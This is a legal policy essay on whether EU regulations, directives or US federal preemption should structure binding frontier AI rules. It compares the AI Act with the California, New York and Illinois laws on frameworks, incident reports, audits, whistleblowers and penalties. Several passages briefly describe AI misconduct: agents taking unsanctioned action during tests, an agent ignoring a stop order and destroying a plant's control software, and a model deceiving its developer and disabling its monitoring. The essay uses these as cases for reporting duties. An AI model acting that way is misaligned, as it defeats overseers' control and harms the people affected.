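# Regulations versus Directives as Models for Binding Frontier AI Rules

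## Regulations, directives and preemption

The European Union binds its 27 member states mainly through regulations and directives. A regulation applies as written in every state, while a directive sets a result that each state must reach by a deadline through its own law. The United States has no equivalent of the directive, and its lawyers argue instead about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Any group of states that wants binding rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) has to choose one of these structures or combine them.

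"General-purpose" means a single model can write software, translate a contract and explain a blood test, while older AI systems each did one job. Only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, have the money and computing power to train frontier models. Each company trains a model once and serves it over the internet to customers in most of the world.

The choice between a regulation and a directive matters more for frontier AI than for products such as lifts. A lift goes into one building, where a local firm maintains it and a national inspector can visit. Most French installers will never notice if Polish lift rules differ from their own. A frontier developer has to deal with every difference, because all the national rules apply to the same company and the same model. Weak rules in one state also affect people elsewhere. If that state lets a dangerous model through, people in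 other states can use it or suffer from what others do with it.

### Regulations and directives in the EU treaty

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated version, European Union, 2012) defines a regulation as "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A directive binds the states it is addressed to only "as to the result to be achieved" and leaves national authorities "the choice of form and methods". The article also provides for recommendations, which are not binding, and decisions, which can bind a single named company or state and so suit applying a rule to one case.

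A law is directly applicable if it takes effect inside a state without any national act. EUR-Lex's *European Union regulations*, a summary from the EU's official law database, gives the example of REACH, the 2006 chemicals regulation. Chemicals makers in Portugal and Finland came under the same text without either country's parliament having to pass anything. People can also rely on a regulation in a national court, against the state or against each other. A few states have opt-outs from certain regulations. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is a regulation, and EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, notes that states need not turn its requirements into national legislation.

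EU member states must pass national law to carry out a directive, a step called transposition. EUR-Lex's *European Union directives* gives the example of the 2003 Working Time Directive, which sets mandatory rest periods and a limit on weekly hours, while each state writes its own law on how they apply. States generally have two years to transpose a directive. They must then send their measures to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which, according to EUR-Lex's *Transposition*, examines whether the national text meets the directive's aims.

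If a state fails to transpose a directive on time, individuals can invoke it in court against that state, provided it is clear, precise and unconditional and gives them rights, but they cannot invoke it against another private party. Frontier developers are private companies, so in a state that missed the deadline, a directive on frontier AI would give citizens no direct claim against them.

### One legal basis for both forms

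The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. For goods and services that cross borders, that power usually comes from Article 114 of the same treaty. It allows the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, to adopt "measures" that bring national laws closer together for the sake of the internal market (European Union, 2020). These measures can be regulations or directives. Article 115 allows only directives, and the Council must be unanimous. Where a treaty article names no type of act, the European Union's *Article 296* lets the institutions choose case by case, within the principle of proportionality (roughly, that the EU should not intrude further than its aim requires).

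The choice between a regulation and a directive is mostly a matter of policy. Legislators have used Article 114 for both, as the main basis of the AI Act, which is a regulation, and as the basis of a 2011 directive on consumer rights. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission justified choosing a regulation by arguing that direct applicability would reduce legal fragmentation and help a single market for AI to develop.

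### Minimum and maximum harmonisation

EU lawyers call the alignment of national laws harmonisation. Minimum harmonisation lets states exceed the common rule, while maximum (or full) harmonisation lets them neither exceed nor undercut it. EU law has applied both approaches to the same consumer right at different times.

The European Union's *Directive 97/7/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1997) covered contracts made at a distance, such as mail order. It gave consumers "at least seven working days" to withdraw without penalty and let states adopt stricter provisions. National laws then diverged. Across the EU's consumer directives, cooling-off periods came to range from seven to 15 days, with some states counting working days and others calendar days.

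Legislators reversed course in the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011). Distance selling had grown strongly within countries but much less across borders. In the preamble, they partly blamed divergent national rules, which raised traders' costs and reduced consumers' confidence. Article 4 therefore forbids states to keep or introduce diverging provisions, "including more or less stringent provisions", except where the directive itself allows them. The withdrawal period rose from seven days to 14, which a consultation submission from Ireland's Commission for Communications Regulation lists among the directive's important amendments. Most consumers gained, but a state that had given shoppers 15 days could no longer do so, because a maximum rule lowers protection in the strictest states as well as raising it in the laxest.

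### Three questions behind two labels

In ordinary usage, "regulation" suggests a strict, uniform law and "directive" a loose one. These labels combine three questions that a drafter can settle separately: who writes the operative text (the words that a company must obey and a judge applies), whether a lower government may go further than the common rule, and who enforces it.

Article 288 directly addresses only who writes the text, and even on that it gives less guidance than it seems to, because legislators often leave parts of a regulation for states to fill in. The Dutch central bank, DNB, explains that under a regulation "national law no longer plays a role", which is too strong as a general description, though states may not convert a regulation into national law and conflicting national law must yield. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets each state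 choose the age, from 13 to 16, at which a child can consent alone to an online service's use of personal data. The Commission's AI proposal likewise left states room to organise their own market surveillance (checks on products already on sale) and to support innovation in their own ways.

Under the 2011 directive, every national parliament wrote its own law on distance selling, but each had to include the same 14-day withdrawal period. States had a choice only on lesser points. They could exempt doorstep sales below a value they set themselves, up to 50 euros, keep their own language requirements for contracts, and extend the protection to start-ups or charities, which the directive does not count as consumers. A trader selling into ten countries under this directive met less variety in the rules on withdrawal than an online service meets under the GDPR in the rules on children's consent.

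Whether states may go further than an EU act depends on the act's content and on Article 114, and hardly at all on whether it is a regulation or a directive. Article 114 allows exceptions to both on the same terms. A state that wants to keep an existing national provision after the EU has harmonised a field must notify the Commission and justify the provision by the protection of the environment or the working environment, or by one of the major needs listed in another treaty article, such as public security or health. A state that wants to introduce a new provision faces a much harder test. It needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem that is specific to that state and arose after the EU acted. The Commission then has six months to approve or reject the provision, which counts as approved if the Commission does not respond. In complex cases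 that pose no danger to human health, the Commission can take up to six months more.

Hardly any national rule on frontier AI could pass the test for new provisions. The dangers that worry governments most, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, have little to do with the working environment and are not specific to any one member state. Drafters who want states to be able to react to such dangers therefore have to provide for this in the act itself. One way is the safeguard clause that Article 114 requires harmonising acts to include "in appropriate cases", which lets states take provisional measures under EU control.

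The 1997 directive left enforcement to national law, and states could give the power to sue to public bodies, consumer organisations or trade associations. Most regulations also lack a European enforcer. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, supervisory authorities in every member state would have enforced a single text, and the Commission estimated that they would need between one and 25 full-time posts per country. The chance of catching a breach would have differed greatly between a state with one post and a state with 25, even though the law was the same. The final AI Act made an exception for general-purpose models, which the Commission itself supervises.

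### Floors and ceilings in the United States

In the United States, a federal statute applies directly to people and companies in every state. Congress has no equivalent of a directive because the Constitution bars it from ordering state legislatures to pass laws. The open question is how much state law survives alongside the federal statute. Preemption follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land".

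Congress can set a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules, or a ceiling, which also displaces stricter ones. The non-profit ChangeLab Solutions gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor. The Act displaces state and local pollution standards weaker than the federal one but allows stricter ones, which states have adopted. A floor is roughly equivalent to minimum harmonisation and a ceiling to maximum harmonisation, except that the federal text binds companies without any state having to act.

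Whether a given statute is a floor or a ceiling is often a matter for judges. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a guide for Congress from its own research service, sort the case law into two branches. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation displaces state law in so many words. It is implied when courts infer the displacement from the law's structure and purpose, and they do so in several ways:

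- Field preemption applies where federal rules are so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for the states. Nuclear safety is one such field.
- Impossibility preemption applies where a company cannot comply with both federal and state law. Courts read "cannot" generously, and have found compliance impossible even where the company could have stopped selling the product.
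- Obstacle preemption applies where state law frustrates a federal aim, such as a uniform national system or a deliberate ceiling.

Congress can protect a category of state law from preemption by adding a savings clause. The Supreme Court has also at times presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless that purpose is clear. Adkins and colleagues show, however, that the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

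Omitting state law from an AI statute is risky for drafters because the statute could still displace some of it, and companies and states would learn how much only after years in court. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car safety rules blocked certain lawsuits under state law, even though the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them.

### Uniform text against national choice

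People who favour a single text say it closes gaps and spares companies conflicting duties. Alan Untereiner, a defender of preemption quoted by Adkins and colleagues, warned that without it national businesses face "complicated, overlapping, and sometimes even conflicting legal regimes". Untereiner also argued that a federal scheme gives complex subjects to expert regulators with a national view, whereas local officials and juries have less information. The EU's legislators made much the same argument about cost in 2011.

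"Conflicting" covers two situations. When one state required seven days for returns and another 15, a trader could obey both by offering 15 days to everyone, though this cost money. Duties are incompatible only when one state forbids what another demands, for instance if one ordered a developer to publish its safety tests and another ordered it to keep them secret. Compatible differences are a weaker argument for a single text, particularly when the companies concerned are among the richest in the world, so the case for one depends largely on which situation frontier developers face.

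The case for letting nations or states choose their own rules rests on adaptation and experiment. In the American debate, its defenders argue that states can try different policies, that citizens have more say closer to home, and that state courts compensate people for harms that regulators failed to foresee. The legal scholar Roderick Hills goes further, arguing that states need not be good regulators for their laws to be useful, because those laws push Congress to regulate more honestly.

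Frontier AI makes it harder to treat one state's rules as an experiment that others can learn from. A stricter water standard in one state doesn't affect factories elsewhere, so other states can compare the results. But a developer facing a strict AI rule in one state may withdraw its model there, and other governments then learn little about whether the rule made anyone safer. Or it may change its single model for every customer, in which case the strict state has in effect legislated for its neighbours, who had no vote.

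## Deciding which duties must be the same everywhere

A strict rule in one state can affect customers in all the others, so drafters have to decide how much of a frontier AI law the states should share. A typical law has eight parts, and they do not all need the same treatment. The law defines which models and companies it covers. It requires companies to write a safety framework (a document on how the company finds and limits the most serious risks), assess the risks of each model, report serious incidents, and protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. Some laws also require an outside audit. Most protect employees who report dangers, and all set penalties.

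### Subsidiarity and proportionality

Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union limits when and how the EU may act in place of its member states. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the EU may act in a field it shares with the states, such as the internal market, only if the states cannot achieve the aim well enough alone and the EU can do better because of the action's scale or effects. Under the principle of proportionality, the EU may not intrude further than the aim requires. This applies to the form of an act as well as its content, and so to the choice between a regulation and a directive. A protocol to the Treaty of Amsterdam (1997) stated that, other things being equal, "directives should be preferred to regulations". The protocol that replaced it in 2009 dropped the sentence, so the Commission did not have to overcome this presumption when it proposed the AI Act as a regulation.

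National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposal breaches subsidiarity. If the objections represent at least a third of the parliaments' votes, the Commission must review the proposal, but it may decide to keep it. Parliaments have reached that threshold only a few times. EU judges also give legislators wide discretion and look mainly for obvious errors.

In 2021 the Commission argued for the AI Act on the grounds that AI is built into products and services that move freely across the internal market, so states acting alone could not control it. This argument is convincing for the law as a whole, but it is much less helpful in deciding whether Finland and Portugal need the same procedure for protecting a whistleblower. Subsidiarity is more useful to a drafter who applies it to one duty at a time.

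California and Illinois have faced the same question about their own cities, and both chose statewide rules. California's law overrides local rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted since January 2025, and Illinois made regulating frontier models an exclusive power of the state.

### Four tests for uniformity

A duty needs a common text if the harm it addresses crosses borders, if differing versions would conflict, or if a developer could escape a strict version by moving. It can vary if local knowledge would improve the rule.

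Harm from frontier models crosses borders because training fixes a model's abilities and every product built on the model inherits them, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. For example, whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on the developer's training data and safety tuning, and the images can appear wherever people use the model. Most of a frontier AI law deals with harm that crosses borders in this way.

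There is more dispute over whether differing duties conflict or only add paperwork. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments. Christoph (2026) argues that companies can split AI compliance by market. Companies that rebuilt their data systems to obey the GDPR had no reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere, but an AI developer can sell an identical model everywhere and supply full documentation only in Europe. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market costs so much that the code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it. Each argument holds for some duties. A developer can cheaply send a longer risk summary to Brussels than to Sacramento, but a safeguard trained into the model reaches every customer unless the developer maintains a second version. For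 roughly this reason, Christoph makes an exception for frontier models.

A developer gains little by moving its headquarters, because these laws apply where its models are sold or used. The AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is established, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state.

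Before release, though, location matters a good deal. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and New York's law doesn't cover a model that a company trains and uses only in Texas. Dangerous behaviour can start at that stage. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone counted 19 such events in ten test runs. The case for a common rule is therefore stronger before release than after it, when several governments already have authority over the developer.

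Local knowledge helps with only a few of the duties, such as judging whether a model is manipulating voters in Hungarian. Counting training operations or testing how accurately a model answers questions about pathogens takes the same skill in any country.

### The duties in the EU and three American states

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's legislature passed the first version of its law in June 2025, then rewrote it to follow California's closely. The current text is the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported the governor's signature on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the Illinois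 General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden, describes Illinois as the third state to act and the first to require outside audits. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The AI Act states them in a few broad sentences, and the detail is in the code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the code with the state laws.

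| | EU (AI Act and code) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Training compute (operations used in training) | 10^25 for the full duties, 10^23 for basic ones; the Commission can add models below 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
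| Revenue test | None | Above $500 million a year for the fuller duties | Same as California | Same as California |
| Harms that developers must assess | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, risks to fundamental rights | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, and loss of control, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property | Same as California | Same as California |
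| Outside checks | Outside evaluation of the model, with two exceptions | None required, but developers must disclose any | None required, but developers must disclose any | Yearly independent audit of compliance |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
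| Whistleblower protection | Yes, through a separate directive | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The EU's main threshold, 10^25 operations, is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts rest on outside estimates, because developers rarely publish the figures. Above 10^25, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according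 to the text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. The Commission can therefore learn of a model that is still in training, which partly makes up for the exemption before release. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have only basic duties, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content.

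All three American state laws require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a short transparency report and to report critical safety incidents, but their main fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A start-up with revenue of $400 million that trained such a model and hid a fatal incident would break all three laws, and none of them provides a fine for it.

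### One incident and its reports

Suppose a large Californian developer has signed the EU code and sells a model trained with 3×10^26 operations in Europe and the United States. A Portuguese water company uses the model as an agent to run its pumps. The agent ignores an order to stop and destroys the plant's control software beyond repair, and untreated water reaches people's homes. One person dies, and others are still drinking the water. The developer learns all of this, including its model's role, at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 (day 0).

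All four laws cover the incident. Under the state laws, it counts as loss of control of a frontier model causing death. These laws require developers to report any critical incident involving their frontier models, wherever the harm occurs, so a death in Portugal is reportable in Illinois. New York adds only that the model must have a link with the state.

| Deadline | Recipient | Source of the deadline |
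|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 9 a.m. (Tuesday 2 March) | A police or public safety authority with jurisdiction, here most plausibly a Portuguese one | 24-hour rule in all three states, because lives are at imminent risk |
| Day 2 (Wednesday 3 March) | The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models | EU code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Day 3, 9 a.m. (Thursday 4 March) | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services; Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general | 72-hour rules |
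| Day 5 (Saturday 6 March) | The AI Office | EU code: if the incident is also a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Day 10 (Thursday 11 March) | The AI Office | EU code: death of a person |
| Day 15 (Tuesday 16 March) | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 |
| Day 15 (Tuesday 16 March) | The AI Office | EU code: harm to health, property, rights or the environment |

The EU tiers bind only companies that use the code. The Act itself requires developers to report "without undue delay", and the European Commission's *Recital 115* lists national authorities as recipients alongside the Commission, so the Portuguese authority should also receive the report.

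The schedule is less of a burden than it looks, because a developer can meet every deadline except the 24-hour one by sending a single document to six addresses by Wednesday. All three states require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement and a note on whether the incident arose from the company's own internal use of the model. The EU also requires possible corrective measures. A single call to the right emergency authority in Portugal would probably meet the 24-hour deadline for all three states.

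Governments face the more serious problem. California could be the last to learn of an incident at a company on its own territory, 13 days after the AI Office. The three states may pass reports on to other authorities but have no duty to, so an official in Illinois who receives a report can't be sure that anyone in California has seen it.

Other incidents would be reported only in the EU or only in the three states. If one person dies after following a chatbot's medical advice, the death can be a serious incident under the AI Act, whose definition includes an AI malfunction that leads even indirectly to a death. It is not a critical safety incident in the three states unless the developer lost control of the model, somebody tampered with its weights or the harm was catastrophic. If a model deceives its developer and disables its own monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe,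 the developer must report it in all three states even if nobody is hurt. That incident is outside the AI Act's definition, which requires actual harm. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms than any state law, which is right overall, but the states go further on dangerous incidents that cause no harm.

A study by Gomez and colleagues, summarised by Schwab and colleagues, likewise finds that California and the EU differ in the categories of harm themselves. No single law is the strictest on incidents, so a developer has to work from the combined list. Even specialists find it hard to keep that list accurate. CSIS, for example, gives Illinois's usual deadline as 15 days, but the enacted text sets 72 hours. This evidence is a stronger case for a common definition of an incident than for a common deadline.

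### Frameworks, weights, audits and staff

The three states differ least on the duty to have a safety framework. Each lists ten topics that large developers must cover, in nearly the same words. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, policy analyst Justine Gluck compares the first two laws. She found that California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic and New York how it "handles" it, a difference she says may not be substantive. One document will satisfy both laws. A shared text is easy to justify because the harm the duty addresses crosses borders and local knowledge adds little, though the present laws work tolerably without one.

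In risk assessment, tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks give the same result wherever they are run, so repeating them in each state would waste scarce experts' time. The EU code also covers large-scale manipulation, a societal risk that depends on a country's language, media and elections. For that risk, a common method with national contributions would probably find more than a test in English alone.

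The case for a single standard is strongest for protecting model weights. A thief who copies the weights from one poorly guarded data centre can run the model anywhere, and the developer can choose where to keep its copies. A strict rule in one state therefore protects that state's residents only if the weights are guarded as strictly everywhere else they are stored. Current laws are loose. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity, and the states require a large developer to describe and follow its own practices for securing unreleased weights.

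Illinois law and the EU code both provide for outside checks, but of different things. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, so people in other states also benefit. The EU code calls for outsiders to evaluate the model itself, though a company may skip this if the model resembles one already considered safe or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. An Illinois audit would therefore not replace a European evaluation, or the reverse.

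The main argument for a common audit standard is the shortage of auditors. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no audit requirement, and New York dropped a similar one. If ten states each demanded a separate audit under their own rules, the few qualified firms would spend their time repeating one another's work. States could avoid this by accepting one another's audits, even if their laws differed.

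Whistleblower protection is the best candidate for national variation because it depends on labour law and the courts that apply it. California lets employees seek a quick court order against retaliation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Illinois lets staff go to its emergency agency as well as its attorney general. New York's amended law has no such protection, and a developer could in principle place its safety staff there. That possibility calls for a common minimum, with procedures left to each state. The EU does much the same. Although the AI Act is a regulation, CSIS notes that it relies on the EU's whistleblowing directive for this duty. The Act also lets member states keep or introduce laws that better protect workers when employers use AI.

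Penalties vary most in size. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the EU maximum would be $1.5 billion, while the highest American fine would be $3 million for a repeated violation. Fines from different governments add up, so a low maximum in one place doesn't weaken a high one elsewhere. If a company breaks its own framework once, California, New York and Illinois could each fine it up to $1 million. Uniform penalties matter less than having at least one government that can impose and collect a heavy fine.

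### Differences that add up and differences that conflict

A developer can handle nearly all the differences among these four laws by following the strictest rule or filing more documents. It can report within two or three days everywhere, hire an auditor for Illinois and an evaluator for the EU, and give all its staff the Californian protections. It can keep its records for the EU's ten years or the usual American period, the life of the model plus five years, whichever ends later. Some duties must be met separately in each state. New York and Illinois each require large developers to pay a share of the cost of running the law and to file a disclosure statement on their ownership and contacts, every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. All three states also require a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use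 of its models, for up to 12 filings a year.

To reduce paperwork, each state can also designate a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to its own or stricter, and developers may then comply by following that rule. The states' conditions differ, so a federal rule could qualify in one state and fail in another. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft federal bill of June 2026 with a 15-day deadline. That matches California's deadline, but New York and Illinois could hardly treat it as equivalent to their 72 hours. Illinois also requires equivalent federal audits. Leaving aside the draft's separate clause on displacing state law, the strictest state's conditions would limit how much a federal rule could reduce paperwork.

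The four laws do not directly conflict, largely because they let developers choose their own safeguards. Each developer writes and publishes a plan, which it must then follow. Conflict becomes more likely when governments prescribe the safeguards. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. If one state ordered a worldwide shutdown while another required uninterrupted service for its hospitals, a developer could not obey both. CSIS finds no shutdown duty in the newer state bills.

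Secrecy rules could also cause conflicts. The state laws let a developer redact a published framework to protect trade secrets or to comply with federal or state law, but they do not mention foreign law. An EU rule requiring a company to keep certain test results confidential could therefore conflict with an American duty to publish them, unless another ground for redaction applied. California's SB 53 does make an exception where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

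The clearest real conflict so far comes from outside AI safety law. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to block non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model in order to evaluate it. While such an order was in force, a developer could not have given the Commission's European staff access without breaking American law. Common rules on frameworks, audits and deadlines would not remove this conflict, because governments keep control over national security. The same gap exists within the EU, since the AI Act does not affect member states' national security powers.

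## Letting each state write its own law from a directive

A directive on whistleblower protection, or on any other duty suited to national variation, would require 27 legislatures to write that duty into law, and they would do so at different speeds and in different words.

### From adoption to the Court of Justice

When Parliament and the Council adopt a directive, they set a deadline for transposition. Until then, states may not pass measures that would seriously compromise the result the directive requires, as the Court of Justice of the European Union held in a 1997 Belgian waste case. A ministry in each state drafts a bill or, where national law allows, a decree that needs no vote in parliament. Some ministries copy the directive's words, which keeps the national text close to the original but also keeps its vague phrases. Others rewrite it in terms that local judges already know, which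 can change its meaning. The government then notifies the Commission, which checks the text first for completeness and later for correctness.

If a state does not send a complete notification in time, the Commission opens an infringement procedure with a letter of formal notice, which the state normally has two months to answer. The Commission can then issue a reasoned opinion, which sets out the breach and a final deadline, and after that take the state to the Court. Letters of formal notice are routine. According to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026), one batch in September 2026 went to nearly every member state, and 18 states received a letter for missing the deadline on parts of the new electricity market rules.

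In most infringement cases, the Court can fine a state only in a second judgment, after the state has failed to comply with the first. The treaty makes an exception for states that fail to notify the measures they have taken to implement a directive, and the Commission can then ask for a lump sum and daily payments in the first case. The money goes to the EU budget rather than to the people who went without the law's protection.

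The process is slow. The European Commission reported in *Enforcement tools*, its single market review, that infringement cases of all kinds lasted an average of 44.5 months in 2025. States that lost in Court then took another 64 months to comply. Informal talks work better. The Commission closed 75% of its preliminary dialogues with governments without opening a formal case.

### What people can claim from a late state

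Paola Faccini Dori signed up for an English correspondence course at Milan's central station. A 1985 EU directive gave consumers the right to cancel such contracts, but Italy had not transposed it, so in 1994 the Court held that she could not use it against the seller. National judges must interpret existing law in line with a directive as far as they can, but they cannot create a right that national law does not contain.

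The remaining option is to sue the state for damages. In *Francovich* (1991), Italian workers whose insolvent employers owed them wages sued Italy for failing to set up the guarantee fund that a directive required. The Court held that a state must compensate people for such a failure if the directive gives rights to individuals, its text makes clear what those rights are, and the state's breach caused the loss. In 1996 the Court added that missing the deadline without taking any measures is always a serious enough breach. Andrea Francovich received no compensation because the Court later ruled that the directive did not cover his kind of employer.

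The condition that a directive must give rights to individuals would defeat most claims over a late directive on frontier AI. When a German bank collapsed, its customers sued Germany and won compensation for the late transposition of a directive that guaranteed deposits up to 20,000 ecus (the forerunner of the euro). They lost their claim for the rest of their savings, because the Court held in 2004 that the EU's rules on bank supervision gave depositors no right to competent supervision. Rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and the protection of model weights resemble those on bank supervision, since developers owe these duties to the public at large or to an authority. A person harmed by an unreported fault would probably have no claim against the state for its delay.

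### How often states are late or wrong

The European Commission's latest annual Single Market Scoreboard counts notifications up to 5 December 2025 and covers 1,022 directives. The average state had failed to transpose 1.1% of them, up from 0.8% a year earlier, and 13 states met the target of 1% or less, down from 22. Overdue directives were 9.7 months late on average, down from 11.9, partly because many newly missed deadlines lowered the average.

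The 1.1% figure understates the problem for a new law, because most of the 1,022 directives are old and states have had years to catch up. For the seven directives with deadlines between September and November 2025, the Commission found a deficit of 61.9%, with 117 of the 189 national notifications missing or incomplete. A drafter who chose a directive for frontier AI should therefore expect most states to be late, at least for the first few months.

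The share of incorrectly transposed directives was also 1.1%. The true share is probably higher, because the Commission was still examining a very large number of national measures and had opened 92 new cases over incorrect transposition in a year, up from 40. Errors can go unchallenged for a long time. In 2026 the Commission opened procedures against Spain and Malta for incorrectly transposing a duty to review water permits from a directive of 2000.

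*Complying with Europe* (2005), by Gerda Falkner, Oliver Treib and colleagues, examined six labour-law directives in 15 states. It found that overstretched ministries, misread texts and links to unrelated domestic disputes caused more of the missed deadlines than deliberate resistance, which explained few of them. It also found lasting national habits. Nordic governments generally transposed directives on time even when they disliked them, while some other countries did nothing until the Commission intervened.

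France currently shows both overload and linkage. Its government passes many EU rules in catch-all bills. ActuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain* describes a new one with 52 articles on subjects from foreign investment to environmental crime. The government introduced it before parliament had adopted the previous one. The bill also contains provisions for the AI Act, since even a regulation needs some supporting national law.

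### Gold-plating

Some states go beyond what a directive requires when they transpose it, a practice known as gold-plating. A ministry may extend the rules to more companies, add a procedure, or keep an older, stricter national rule. This is lawful under minimum harmonisation but usually a breach under maximum harmonisation.

The EU's first directive on product liability, adopted in 1985, made manufacturers pay for damage from defective products. France was due to transpose it in 1988 but did so in 1998. In 2002 the Court ruled that France had breached EU law by giving consumers more protection than the directive provided, among other things by making distributors as liable as manufacturers. In 2006 it ordered France to pay 31,650 euros a day until it complied.

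Gold-plating may be less common than businesses' frequent complaints suggest. The Davidson Review, which the British government commissioned, concluded in 2006 that needless over-implementation was probably a smaller problem in Britain than critics claimed, though it found some clear examples.

### Clinical trials: from directive to regulation

Companies and hospitals often test a new medicine in several countries at once. The EU's Clinical Trials Directive of 2001, which states had to apply from May 2004, set common rules for authorising trials and protecting patients. But each state's authority and ethics committee still assessed the same trial separately. National rules also differed on basic points, such as which studies the law covered and which side effects the organisation running a trial had to report.

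In its 2012 proposal to replace the directive, the Commission reported that trial applications had fallen by about 25%, from more than 5,000 in 2007 to 3,800 in 2011. The average delay before a trial could start had risen by 90%, to 152 days. Companies needed about twice as many staff to handle authorisations, and their insurance fees had risen by 800%. Administrative costs for non-commercial sponsors, such as universities, had risen by 98%. The Commission warned against blaming the directive alone for the fall in applications, since labour costs and competition from other regions also affected where companies ran their trials. The delays and paperwork are stronger evidence against the directive, because separate national procedures cause them directly.

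The EU replaced the directive with a regulation, as it also did in data protection and much of product safety. The regulation, adopted in April 2014, lets a sponsor file one application through an EU portal, and one state leads the scientific assessment for all the countries involved. But legislators had made its start depend on a working portal, which took years longer to build than planned. The regulation first applied on 31 January 2022, nearly eight years after adoption, and sponsors worked under the old national laws until then.

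Rules in a single text can therefore still start late. If a regulation on frontier AI required developers to report incidents through a new EU portal, its drafters could avoid the same delay by letting developers report by email until the portal was ready.

### NIS2 and the slow catch-up

NIS2, a 2022 directive, requires hospitals, energy networks, transport operators and other critical organisations to manage cybersecurity risks and report incidents. These duties are close to those in frontier AI laws, so its record is particularly relevant. States had until 17 October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and the European Commission sent letters of formal notice to 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline.

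The number of late states then fell at each step. In May 2025 the Commission issued reasoned opinions to 19 governments, according to Brussels Signal's *EU takes France and Spain to court over cybersecurity law delay* (2026). In mid-2026 it took four of them to court: Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands. The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* puts their delay at more than 20 months by then. Pressure from the Commission evidently helps, but it took far longer than the two months each letter allowed. The Commission had proposed amendments to NIS2 in January 2026, so these four states were late in transposing a directive that was already under revision.

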